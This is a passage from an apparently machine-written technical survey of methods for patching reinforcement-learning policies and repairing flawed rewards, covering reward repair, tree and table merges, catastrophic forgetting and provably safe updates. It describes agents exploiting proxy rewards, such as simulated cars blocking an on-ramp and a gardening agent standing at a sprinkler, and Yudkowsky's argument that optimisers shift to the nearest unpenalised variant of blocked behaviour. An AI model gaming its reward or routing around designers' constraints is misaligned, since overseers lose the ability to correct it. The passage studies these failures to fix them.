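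Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks whose rewards have known flaws. In a traffic simulation, the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no one can slow the motorway by joining it. The other tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Within the allowed number of comparisons, the method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. It took an early lead on every task except traffic, where learning a whole reward from preferences did equally well after two rounds. The results are averages of three runs per method, and a program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences in place of people.

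The alternatives fail in ways that show why both parts of the method matter. In the tomato task, the agent should visit every tomato once, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes all tomatoes look watered.

- After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch paid the agent whenever it stood on a tomato, so it stayed on one. This is the corridor's repeated bonus again.
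- A correction learned only from the agent's own runs kept it near the sprinkler. It never saw a run that visited the tomatoes elsewhere.
- With the reference policy but without the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes, and the agent copied it.

The comparison with a reference policy also limits the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions such as error-free preferences, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing from round to round, but it may not be the best. In a small example they give, the agent improves until it beats the reference policy. From then on, the reward ranks every pair correctly, the correction stops changing, and the agent never tries an even better option.

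Repairing the reward takes a lot of data and computation for one local correction. Each round trains a new policy and uses 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks and 6,241 in the pandemic task. By contrast, a user of the Mario system fills in a few menus and waits half a minute. A repaired reward is more reusable, however, because other agents can train on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies on a repaired reward from different random starting points, and these policies performed reliably.

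### Suppressing a learned reward in places

*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malomgré and Simoens, brings reward repair closer to a local patch. It starts with a reward learned from demonstrations. A set of small neural networks learns to compress and reconstruct the demonstrated states, and a state earns a high reward if they reconstruct it well. The networks also accurately reconstruct some states that no expert would visit, so the agent may learn to seek them out.

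A patch lowers the reward around one such state and leaves the networks alone. The corrected reward is

$$r_P(s) = \max\big(0,\ r_0(s) - \lambda\,S_P(s)\big),$$

$$S_P(s) = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_e \alpha_e(s) \sum_{j \in P_e} \eta_j\, \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert z_e(s) - c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $r_0$ is the learned reward, $z_e(s)$ is the compressed form of the state in network $e$, and $\alpha_e(s)$ is the weight of that network for this state. Patch $j$ has a centre $c_j$, a width $\sigma_j$ and a strength $\eta_j$, and $P_e$ is the set of patches that belong to network $e$. For example, with one network, one patch of strength 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, states that would otherwise earn 0.9 earn 0.1 at the centre of the patch, 0.41 at a distance of one width, and 0.79 at two widths. The correction fades with distance, unlike a policy patch, which has a sharp boundary.

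The system finds the places to patch by searching for states that earn a high reward and break a rule. The rule may come from an operator or from the demonstrations, such as a range for each measurement. For each violation, the system proposes a patch and computes its effect on every state in the demonstrations, all of which are protected. If any protected state would lose reward, the system narrows the patch, and it rejects the patch if it still fails at the minimum width. The system treats a patch's effect as zero beyond 3.72 widths, because the exponential never reaches zero and no patch could otherwise pass the test.

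The check protects the reward on those states, but it does not protect the agent's behaviour there. The agent trains on the whole patched reward, so a correction in one place can change what it does elsewhere.

The patches worked well where the rules did not conflict with the demonstrations. Malomgré and Simoens simulated eight four-legged robots that walked in both directions along narrow corridors. After they added a rule to keep right, the robots' time in the correct lane rose from 50% to 98%. A rule about distance from others cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. But when the keep-right rule was strong enough to produce 96% compliance, none of the eight training runs reached a 50% success rate.

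A harder test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns a reward for each checkpoint it passes. The new rules limited its speed, body tilt and hip speed. The demonstrations broke each rule in 30% to 35% of states, so protecting every demonstrated state would have ruled out many necessary patches. Patches for such rules are therefore allowed to lower the reward of demonstrated states that break them. For comparison, other agents trained with a check of the rules at every step. The hard version of this check removed the learned reward when a rule was broken, and the smooth version reduced it gradually.

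| Reward used in training | Return | States that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, unpatched | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patched | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Hard check at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Smooth check at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patched agent earned more reward but still broke a rule most of the time. The agent gets the same reward for passing checkpoints whether or not it obeys the rules, and the patches don't change that part of the reward. The agent with the hard check obeyed the rules mainly because it barely moved. Neither method guarantees compliance, because the checks only change the reward during training, while a shield overrides the action. Most of the runs also stopped at about half of the planned training, so Malomgré and Simoens call these results exploratory.

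They recommend directly checking rules that are easy to compute. Patches make more sense when a judgement is slow or expensive, such as a human review, because the system needs the judgement only while building the patch. Their experiments used only easily computed rules, so this advantage is still untested.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who correct a reward have to anticipate how the agent will respond. In the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, argues that the agent will often switch to a close variant of the behaviour they meant to stop. Suppose an optimiser considers $X$ the best option, and its designers add a penalty $P$ for $X$ and everything they think is like it. The next-best option may be $X'$, the option most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$. If the designers penalise $X'$ too, the problem recurs when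 the optimiser's range of options grows. Yudkowsky compares this to people and firms that respond to a new law by doing the most similar thing that is still legal.

He gives three conditions under which to expect this:

- The system is searching for whatever best meets its criterion, so it carries on when one option closes.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses they could forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role.
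- The system's criterion doesn't fully capture what the designers value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to forbid bad moves one by one.

A frozen policy patch does not meet the first condition, because nothing searches for a way round the replacement actions once they are in the policy. Suppose the corridor has a second exit next to cell 3 that also gives a reward of 1. A designer who forgot about it could correct the reward by penalising the move into cell 4 without the key. An agent retrained on this reward would leave through the second exit and earn 0.9 without the key. The policy patch that goes left from cells 1 and 2 without the key would still work, because its actions do not depend on the exits.

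The patch has gaps too. If the agent started in cell 3, it would be outside the patch's scope and would leave without the key. But training does not steer the agent towards this gap, so the harm depends on how often the agent happens to start there. A gap in a patched reward does more harm if it gives the agent a high return, because training will then lead the agent to it.

The system searches while it computes the policy patch. This search lasts only seconds, and in a small level the designer can check most of the alternatives, so the second condition is weaker. The third condition still holds, because a bot that earns its reward for killing an enemy and then falls into a pit has found a variant that the designer did not intend. Freezing the patch preserves this mistake but does not make it worse.

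A patched reward can meet all three conditions when it is optimised again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results only partly support the argument. When they trained agents on their repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task it eventually deteriorated, which suggests that the longer training found a weakness the repair had missed. The Ant experiment is weaker evidence. The agent kept breaking the rules because the checkpoints still rewarded it for doing so, and the results do not show whether it moved to states just outside the patches.

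The two repair methods also try to find the variants first. Preference-Based Reward Repair trains a new policy after each correction and compares its behaviour again, but a person can reject only what appears in the runs they see. Before any agent trains on the patched reward, Malomgré and Simoens' system searches it for further violations for up to 100 rounds, but it can find only violations of rules that somebody has written down.

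A policy patch loses its protection if training continues after the merge. In the corridor, leaving without the key still earns more under the original reward, so further training would undo the patch without the agent needing to find a variant. A designer who wants the agent to keep learning has to correct the reward as well, and then the argument applies in full.

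## Merging the patch into the policy

Training in the restricted environment produces a replacement policy, and merging copies it into the base policy within the patch's scope. Whether the merge also affects states outside that scope depends on how the base policy stores its decisions. A table has a separate entry for every state, so a merge can change only the entries within scope. A set of decision trees stores scores for whole regions of states, so a change affects every state in a region but none outside it. In a neural network, changing one weight can affect the output in any state.

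### Overwriting a table

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi merge a patch by overwriting the base policy's action in every state whose feature values match the user's description.

In the corridor, the replacement policy covers only the states where the agent is in cell 1 or 2 without the key, because every training attempt ends when the agent takes the key. The table shows the merged policy for two possible scopes.

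| State | Base policy | Scope "cell 1 or 2, key not held" | Scope "cell 1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, no key | right | left | left |
| Cell 2, no key | right | left | left |
| Cell 3, no key | right | right | right |
| Cell 0, key | right | right | right |
| Cell 1, key | right | right | left |
| Cell 2, key | right | right | left |
| Cell 3, key | right | right | right |

With the wider scope, the agent takes the key and then moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever. The loop comes from the overwritten entry for being in cell 1 while holding the key, a state the agent never visited in training. Overwriting only visited states would have avoided the problem.

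But such a system would also correct the agent only where it had practised. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi want one correction to apply to all similar situations so that users have to give less feedback. Their bot's state has 17 features, which allow about 62 million combinations, although many can't occur in the game. A description that fixes the enemy's horizontal and vertical distance matches about 1.26 million of them. Three successful attempts visit very few of these, and the published method doesn't specify which action the bot should take in matching states it never visited. The system could keep the old action in those states, which is safer, or copy the action from the most similar visited state, which spreads the correction further.

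### The value update

The Mario system also stores a value for each state, and it updates these values within the scope by the rule

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + 0.1\,V_{\text{fix}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{fix}}$ is the value computed with the goal-only reward. In the corridor, the patched values move away from the truth:

| State | Old value | $V_{\text{fix}}$ | New value | Actual return after the patch |
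|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, no key | 0.81 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.656 |
| Cell 2, no key | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.590 |

With the detour, the original return starting from cell 2 falls to 0.590, but the stored value rises to 0.99. The update adds $V$, which counts the original reward, to $V_{\text{fix}}$, which counts only the subgoal. A goal-only reward is never negative, so the update can't lower a value, however much the patch reduces the original return. Merging the same patch twice would raise the stored value of cell 2 to 1.08, although no route in the corridor returns more than 1.

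The new values don't match any fixed bonus for taking the key, so they aren't a consistent record of how much the designer wants it. The value for cell 1 implies a bonus of about 0.25, and the value for cell 2 implies about 0.44.

The wrong values don't affect how the bot plays, because the system stores its actions separately, but they matter when something else uses them. The system's explanations group states by value, so cell 2 without the key now falls in the same range as the cell next to the exit, and only the check that grouped states take the same action keeps them apart. A designer who recomputed the policy by looking one step ahead at these values would lose the patch, because going right from cell 2 leads to 0.9 and going left to 0.82. Raising the factor above 0.1 doesn't help. Above 0.19, the agent would go left from cell 2 but turn round in cell 1, because the update raises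 the value of cell 2 and leaves the value of cell 0 unchanged.

Recomputing the merged policy's values from the original reward fixes this, giving 0.656 and 0.590. The calculation is routine when the values are stored in a table, and it also lets the designer see how much return the patch loses under the original reward.

### Patches that find their own scope

In the Mario system, the user decides where a patch applies. Kim and Uther ask the user only for starting points and let the algorithm work out the rest. Their base is an approximate Q function $\hat Q$, which is compact because it ignores some distinctions between states. The patch is a partial table of Q values that takes precedence wherever it has an entry:

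$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} Q_{\text{patch}}(s,a) & \text{if the patch has an entry for } (s,a) \\ \hat Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They illustrate the method with two characters who walk home on separate paths. Each loses 1 for every turn before getting home and earns 10 for the final step, but the pair earns 100 instead if both take that step on the same turn. The approximation treats the characters as independent and adds their separate Q values. If one is a single step from home and the other is two steps away, the approximation gives 19 for walking on and 18 for having the nearer one wait. Both therefore walk on, although waiting is actually worth 98 because they would get home together.

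The patch starts from seeds, which are state-action pairs where the approximation may be wrong. The user can supply a rule that identifies them, or the algorithm can use statistical tests to compare what happens in the environment with the approximate model and treat every significant mismatch as a seed. In the example, the seed is the final step taken together, which the model predicts to be worth 20.

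The patch grows backwards from each seed. The algorithm corrects the seed's Q value to 100, then recalculates the values of its predecessors, the state-action pairs that can lead to it. One predecessor is "the nearer character waits while the other walks", whose value becomes 98, which is now higher than the value of walking on. The algorithm processes the largest expected changes first.

Left alone, this process eventually adds every pair from which the agent could reach a seed. Kim and Uther therefore limit it in two ways:

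- **Policy bounding** adds an entry only if it changes the action the agent would choose. There is one exception, for a chosen action that can leave the agent in the same state, because its value depends on itself.
- **Utility bounding** gives the patch a fixed capacity. When it is full, the algorithm drops the entry that differs least from $\hat Q$.

#### The method in the corridor

This method can't make the corridor agent fetch the key under the original reward, because the base Q values are already exact. Suppose instead that the exit gives a reward only if the agent has the key, and the base policy keeps its old Q values. The seed is going right from cell 3 without the key, which has an old Q value of 1 but is now worth 0. Without bounds, the patch grows to five of the 14 state-action pairs, all in states without the key. The agent then goes left from cells 1, 2 and 3 until it has the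 key, and the base policy takes it to the exit.

The patch never reaches states where the agent has the key, even though no one specified "key not held" as a condition. The agent can't lose the key once it has it, so none of those states lead to the seed.

Policy bounding can prevent this result. After the seed's correction, the agent turns left in cell 3. The value of going right from cell 2 should then fall from 0.9 to 0.729, which equals the old value of going left. If the agent keeps its old action in a tie, the correction changes no decision, and the bound rejects it. The agent then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. Kim and Uther warn that policy bounding permits only local repairs and may ignore corrections that must spread further.

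#### Results with taxis

Kim and Uther tested the method on a taxi that carries a passenger between stands in a 5×5 grid. The approximate solution treated driving to a given stand as the same task regardless of who was waiting or where they were going. Kim and Uther then changed 40 of the driving actions so that this was no longer true. Some usually sent the taxi sideways, and others usually carried a penalty of 6 instead of 1. They averaged the results over ten runs of 50,000 steps.

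| Solution | Expected reward | Stored Q values |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation without a patch | −6.38 | 632 |
| Patch with policy bounding | 0.58 | 632 + about 1,036 |
| Patch limited to 900 entries | −0.01 | 632 + 900 |
| Patch limited to 800 entries | −1.21 | 632 + 800 |
| Learning from scratch | 0.58 | 3,000 |
| Full table that starts from the approximation | 0.78 | 3,000 |
| Best possible | 1.02 | 3,000 |

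The patch closed about 94% of the gap to the best possible reward and needed a little over half the storage of a full table. But it was not very local. The researchers had changed 1.3% of the state-action pairs, and the patch overrode about 35% of all pairs, because a penalized square in the middle of the grid affects the best route from many other squares.

In a larger version with two taxis that could collide, the patch covered a much smaller share of the table. It stored about 379,000 of the 17.4 million values a full table would have needed, or 2.2%, and improved the reward per trial from −120.4 to −29.1, where the best possible was −28.3. With a limit of 100,000 entries, the reward was still −34.8. Most of the lost reward came from collisions, so correcting a small part of the table gave most of the benefit.

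### Repairing decision trees

Cascioli and colleagues repair policies made of 20 decision trees. Each tree sends a state through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds the scores from all the trees and takes the available action with the highest total. Each state reaches only one leaf per tree, so a repair for that state only needs to change those leaves.

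They start from a list of faults, meaning decisions that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. For each fault $(s_i, a_i)$, the repaired policy must choose some other action in $s_i$. Among all the leaf scores that achieve this, the method picks the ones closest to the old scores:

$$\min_{\nu'} \lVert \nu' - \nu \rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{l} \nu'_{l,a_i} < \max_{a \ne a_i} \sum_{l} \nu'_{l,a} \quad\text{for every fault.}$$

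Here $\nu_{l,a}$ is the old score of action $a$ in leaf $l$, $\nu'$ holds the new scores, and each sum runs over the leaves that state $s_i$ uses. The objective is to minimise the total absolute change in the scores. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here zeros and ones that record which alternative action beats the faulty one. The constraint doesn't specify the alternative, so the repaired policy may replace one fault with another, which a later round of testing has to find.

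#### Why a repair spreads

Other states use the same leaves, so their decisions can change too. Suppose two small trees store the corridor's base policy.

| Tree | Leaf | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cell 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A | Cell 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Key not held | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | Key held | 0 | 0.1 |

With the six-move limit, the fault is that the agent goes right from cell 2 without the key, because "right" scores 0.4 there and "left" scores 0. The method could add 0.41 to the score for "left" in tree B's leaf for "key not held". This would also make the agent go left in cell 1, a state that nobody listed, so it would fetch the key and exit.

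The optimisation could equally add 0.41 to "left" in tree A's leaf for cells 0 to 2. The agent then goes left in those cells even with the key, so it fetches the key and stays at the wall. Both repairs correct the listed fault and change the scores by the same amount, so the optimisation does not favour the good one. With the move limit, the next round of testing would find the agent stuck at the wall and add that decision to the list. Later policies must avoid every fault found so far, and no policy that stays at the wall satisfies both constraints.

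#### Comparison with penalty trees

To find out how much this spreading helps, Cascioli and colleagues compared their method with penalty trees. A penalty tree subtracts a large number from the faulty action's score only if every feature of the state matches, so it corrects exactly one decision in one state. In the corridor, it would turn the agent left in cell 2, but the base policy would still send the agent back from cell 1.

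Both methods received the same list of faults. The table gives the percentage of start states from which the policy could fail and the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Task | Faults | Can fail: before | New leaf scores | Penalty trees | Reaches goal: before | New leaf scores | Penalty trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a line of 30 locations | 11,349 | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
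| Following a car | 2,224 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 | 77.6 |
| Sorting aircraft cargo | 2,574 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 | 88.3 |
| Block stacking, version CI | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Block stacking, version CA | 15 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 |

The car task shows the value of generalization most clearly. The researchers tested the policies from 10,000 start states that they had not used to find faults. Distances and speeds vary continuously in this task, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, and 2,224 separate corrections had no measurable effect.

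The comparison is less fair in the cargo task. The list of faults comes from 22 rounds of testing policies that the leaf method had already altered, and a policy with penalty trees would fail in other places. The car task had only two rounds, so this bias should matter little there.

In version CI of block stacking, repairing a single decision with new leaf scores spread to other decisions and cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 92.0% to 77.7%, because of the cycling described earlier. One penalty tree removed the failures just as completely, and the policy reached the goal slightly more often than before. Cascioli and colleagues call block stacking the only exception to their finding that improving safety did not reduce goal-reaching, but their full results contain another. For a truck on an icy two-way line, failures fell from 100% of start states to zero, but success also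 fell, from 17.2% to 13.8%.

### How wide a scope should be

A patch's scope must include situations the agent hasn't practised but exclude those where the old behaviour was right. In the Mario system, the user sets the scope by describing features, while Kim and Uther's algorithm derives it from the seeds. In a tree ensemble, it depends on the leaf boundaries, which come from the original training and may be unrelated to the mistake.

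Placing a correction well can matter more than getting the overall amount of change right. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) edited a hotel's pricing policy, a table with 9,000 entries for different times, numbers of rooms left and market conditions. Each patch changed the prices in rectangular blocks of the table. A language model proposed patches from reports on where the policy's prices differed from those of a reference policy. The language model's best policy earned 108.47 per available room, compared with 108.75 for the reference. Shuffling the reports so that they attributed the differences to the wrong regions reduced revenue to 94.30. A search program that edited the same table matched the reference's overall mix of prices more closely than the language model did but earned only 98.91. This shows that a good match on average can hide badly placed changes,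 but not that such programs are worse editors, because this one had a smaller search budget.

Describing a patch's scope by relations between things, instead of by particular values, can make it both narrow and general. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repairs household agents whose policy is a set of explicit rules. One agent carried an object to the right cabinet and kept trying to put it inside, although the door was closed. The repair adds a rule to open the container, which applies only if the task is to put an object there, the agent is holding that object and standing at the right container, and the container can open but is closed. These conditions exclude almost every other situation, yet the rule works for any object and any cabinet.

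The corridor patch can use the same idea. Its scope, "cell 1 or 2, key not held", fails if the designer moves the key to cell 3. If the state includes the key's position, the scope can instead be "key not held, and the key is to the left". The agent then goes left for a key in cell 0 or cell 1. If the key is in cell 3, the patch doesn't apply, and the base policy collects the key on its way to the exit. This scope requires features that can express "to the left", which many policies lack.

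### When patches conflict

A patch that works alone may still fail when the policy contains others. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals in similar states can cause unwanted behaviour, and their examples show how easily this could happen. Their printed fixes for the bot that runs into enemies under coins and the bot that jumps in circles use the same two features with the same values, but the first makes the bot jump right to kill the enemy, while the second makes it do a quick jump right to make progress. If a user merged both as printed, the later patch would completely overwrite the earlier one. Twelve of the 13 participants still ended up with a bot that finished the level, so they may have chosen more specific features, or one action may have worked in both places.

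A system could detect such overlaps before merging. Two descriptions overlap unless they give different values to the same feature, so the system would only have to compare them and ask the user which patch should take priority. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi instead propose letting the user choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only at the given place. The system would then have to record the place separately, because the bot's features don't include its position in the level.

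Testing a patch on the base policy won't reveal a conflict with another patch. Suppose the corridor's designer has merged the key patch and then wants to protect a vase in cell 1. They write a second patch with the scope "cell 1" and the action "right", so that the agent leaves that cell as soon as possible. On the base policy this patch changes nothing, since the agent already goes right. On the policy with the key patch, the agent goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 1, so it never gets the key. Merging the patches in the opposite order would restore the route to the key, but the agent would pass the vase again.

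*Local Edits, Global Ripples* (2026) describes a real case in which the patches are written instructions for an agent that builds workflows. One patch limited lookups to newly introduced references, which seemed a sensible way to avoid repeated work. It improved the training score by 0.0465 when tested on the starting policy, but it interacted badly with four patches that had already been accepted. The case doesn't show how common such interactions are, but it supports testing each patch on the policy it will join.

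Other methods avoid overwriting by solving all the corrections together. In Cascioli and colleagues' method, two faults conflict if their states reach the same leaf in every tree but their constraints require different actions. For example, if the corridor's trees never test for the key, no leaf scores can make the agent go left from cell 1 without the key and right from cell 1 with it. The method then finds a smallest set of constraints that can't all hold together and adds a tree that separates the states involved. The new tree's scores start at zero, so it changes no decision until the optimisation adjusts them.

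Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, face the same problem with controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. Their method changes the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. When it finds a possible failure, it searches for actions that keep the system safe for the required number of steps, and goes back a step if there are none. Each successful search produces a constraint. Because constraints from different failures may require incompatible actions in the same cell, the method keeps the earlier constraints and looks for a controller that satisfies all of them. If it can't establish a safe way to continue, it returns "unknown" instead of a repair.

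Solving for all the faults at once can take a long time. Most of Cascioli and colleagues' repairs took seconds, and only the cargo tasks needed extra trees. But with 2,574 faults, the solver ran for 45 hours and the policy grew from 20 trees to 39. With 6,196 faults, the solver ran out of time.

In these methods, a fault rules out an action only in a state where a safe alternative exists, so the demands on any single state are always compatible. Subgoals, however, can conflict. If the agent must fetch the key and must never enter cell 1, no merging rule can satisfy both, and the designer has to decide which one matters more.

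## Patching neural network policies

All of a neural network's decisions depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike a table, it therefore has no separate entry for cell 2 that a patch could overwrite.

### How a correction spreads through shared weights

The smallest network that can learn the key patch has two weights, $w$ and $b$. Its input $x$ is $c$ when the agent holds the key and $-c$ when it doesn't, so $c$ measures how strongly the input signals the key. The network goes right with probability

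$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(wx + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The base policy has $w = 0$ and $b = 3$, so it goes right 95% of the time with or without the key. The designer now trains it in cells 0 to 2, where every attempt ends when the agent takes the key, so the agent practises only without the key. Training stops once the agent goes left 95% of the time there, which means that $wx + b$ has dropped by 6, from 3 to −3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so here it changes $w$ and $b$ in the ratio $-c$ to 1. With the key, $wx + b$ therefore drops by

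$$6 \cdot \frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

| Strength of the key signal, $c$ | Goes right without the key | Goes right with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, any $c$ | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

With $c = 0.5$, the agent fetches the key and then usually walks back towards the wall. Its expected return from cell 0 with the key falls from 0.70 to 0.10, although it never practised in that state. A badly described scope causes the same regression, but here the designer described the scope correctly. The cause is instead the scale of an input, which nobody chose with this patch in mind.

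*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) analyses a network of this form in a similar task, where an agent walks to an apple and carries it home. The agent starts with weights trained only on the way home. When it trains on the whole task, it forgets the way home, and it forgets more when the input that distinguishes the two halves is weaker. It also forgets more when the walk to the apple is longer, because it rarely reaches the second half early in training.

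In a large network, nobody can trace this interference weight by weight. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) compares weight changes from training on a new task with random ones. The random changes caused negligible forgetting. The changes from training aligned strongly with the directions to which the old task is most sensitive, and the error on that task rose sharply. Even a small change to the weights can therefore cause a regression.

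### Forgetting in larger agents

This kind of regression is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues studied it in trained agents practising a longer task that includes states they already handle well. They divide the states into CLOSE, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only by getting through CLOSE. While the agent practises in CLOSE, its behaviour in FAR deteriorates, so it has to relearn that behaviour when it gets there.

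One test used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object round a wall. The base policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two. Plain fine-tuning, meaning further training from the existing weights, did no better than training from scratch. On the last task, the arm's success rate had dropped to zero after 100,000 steps, although the network still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected rooms, the base policy had learned to play from the seventh room onwards. During fine-tuning from the first room, its success in the seventh room fell considerably and never fully recovered, even after the agent reached that room again.

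A patch is an extreme case of the same situation. Its training environment contains only the states where the behaviour should change, so the agent may never revisit other states during training.

### Rehearsal and penalties

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four ways to reduce forgetting. Three add a term to the training objective, and two of these terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the new policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the old policy $\pi_*$. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

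| Method | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal (behavioural cloning) | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(s))$, averaged over stored states from the old training |
| Kickstarting | The same term, averaged over states the agent visits now |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | $\sum_i F_i(\theta_{*,i}-\theta_i)^2$, where $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight $i$ |
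| Episodic memory | Old experience, mixed into the store from which the agent learns |

In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, rehearsal worked best on the robot arm, which completed all four tasks in 80% of runs. In NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, kickstarting worked best and raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. EWC beat plain fine-tuning in every environment but generally did worse than the other methods they tested.

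Kickstarting failed completely on the robot arm. It ties the new policy to the old one in the states the agent visits now, and on the first two tasks the old policy was wrong. A patch has the same problem, because the agent visits the states that need correcting. The rehearsed states should therefore come from outside the patch's scope. In the two-weight network, the designer would also train on states with the key, where the target is "right". The weights could then settle at $w = 3/c$ and $b = 0$, which makes the probability of "right" 5% without the key and 95% with it, however weak the signal.

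Rehearsal can also preserve bad behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that if the old policy is poor, these methods stop it from improving, and that it may be hard to identify the states worth protecting. The designer of a patch has to choose these states anyway, but with rehearsal a mistake affects training as well as the final policy.

### Do large pretrained models forget?

Recent evidence on large models is mixed. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on one robot task after another without any protection against forgetting. They used reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts, froze the original weights $W_0$, and trained only a small correction, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than $W_0$. On one benchmark, average success rose by 24 points to 81%, with almost no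 measurable forgetting (0.3 ± 0.5 points). EWC limited the model's learning, and average success reached only 66%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the stability to combining a large pretrained model, the small correction and learning from current attempts. Removing any one significantly increased forgetting. The experiments took about 3,600 GPU-days, which limited them to three random seeds per method.

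Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that standard reinforcement learning still causes catastrophic forgetting in models that reason about images and text. They used a newer and more varied set of tasks, and argue that earlier evidence to the contrary came from outdated or uniform ones. They trace the problem to the usual KL penalty, which compares the old and new policies on data from the current task, while forgetting comes from drift on earlier tasks. Their alternative stores no old data. It restricts changes to the weights that seem to matter for earlier tasks, and estimates each weight's importance from how far it moved during training.

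In patching, a penalty on current data resists the correction, because all the current data come from states where the behaviour should change. It doesn't directly protect behaviour in other states. Patches may also work less well than Hu and colleagues' results suggest. Each of their robot tasks came with its own written instruction, which helps the network tell the tasks apart, as a large $c$ does in the corridor. A patch often has to change one decision within a task whose instruction stays the same.

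### Limiting the distance from the old policy

A designer can also put a hard limit on how much the policy changes. In 2019, Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, called this corrective reinforcement learning. An existing policy acts as the teacher, and a new policy, the student, looks for the lowest expected cost without moving too far from it:

$$\min_\theta V_\theta(x_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\theta\,\Vert\,\phi) \le \delta.$$

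Here $V_\theta(x_0)$ is the student's expected cost from the start state, $\phi$ is the teacher's weights, and $\delta$ is the largest allowed divergence. The algorithm provably converges to a locally optimal policy within this limit if it starts close enough to one.

The divergence limit $\delta$ becomes a problem when the teacher always takes the same action. The corridor's original base policy never goes left, so a student that never goes right in cell 2 diverges infinitely from it, and no finite $\delta$ permits the patch. Nazari and colleagues therefore let the student disagree completely with the teacher in a chosen share of the states it visits. A corridor agent that fetches the key makes six decisions and disagrees with the teacher on two, so a share of one third would be enough if the reward required the key.

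This allowance limits how much the policy can change but not where, so the agent can use it wherever doing so gains the most reward, including in states that the designer wanted to protect. Nazari and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and suggest it for cases such as an autopilot that should avoid turbulence while keeping close to its usual route.

### Updates with a proof

Rehearsal and penalties make regressions less likely but do not rule them out. A more recent approach calculates in advance how far each weight can move without breaking a requirement, then keeps training within those limits. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) developed the general framework, and *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning.

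SafeAdapt marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. It lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there. It then looks for the largest box around the old weights in which every network chooses a safe action in all the listed states. Each weight $\theta_i$ has its own range, $\theta_i \pm \alpha_i$, and the method maximises $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$ under this safety condition.

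To check a whole box at once, the method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. This needs a smooth condition, so the method requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed $M/(1+M)$, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. In a state with $M$ safe actions, the average safe action then has a probability above $1/(1+M)$, while all the unsafe ones together have less than that, so the most likely action must be safe. During training, the method clips any weight that leaves its range back to the edge. The guarantee holds after every update if the agent always takes its most likely action.

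#### What the box permits in the corridor

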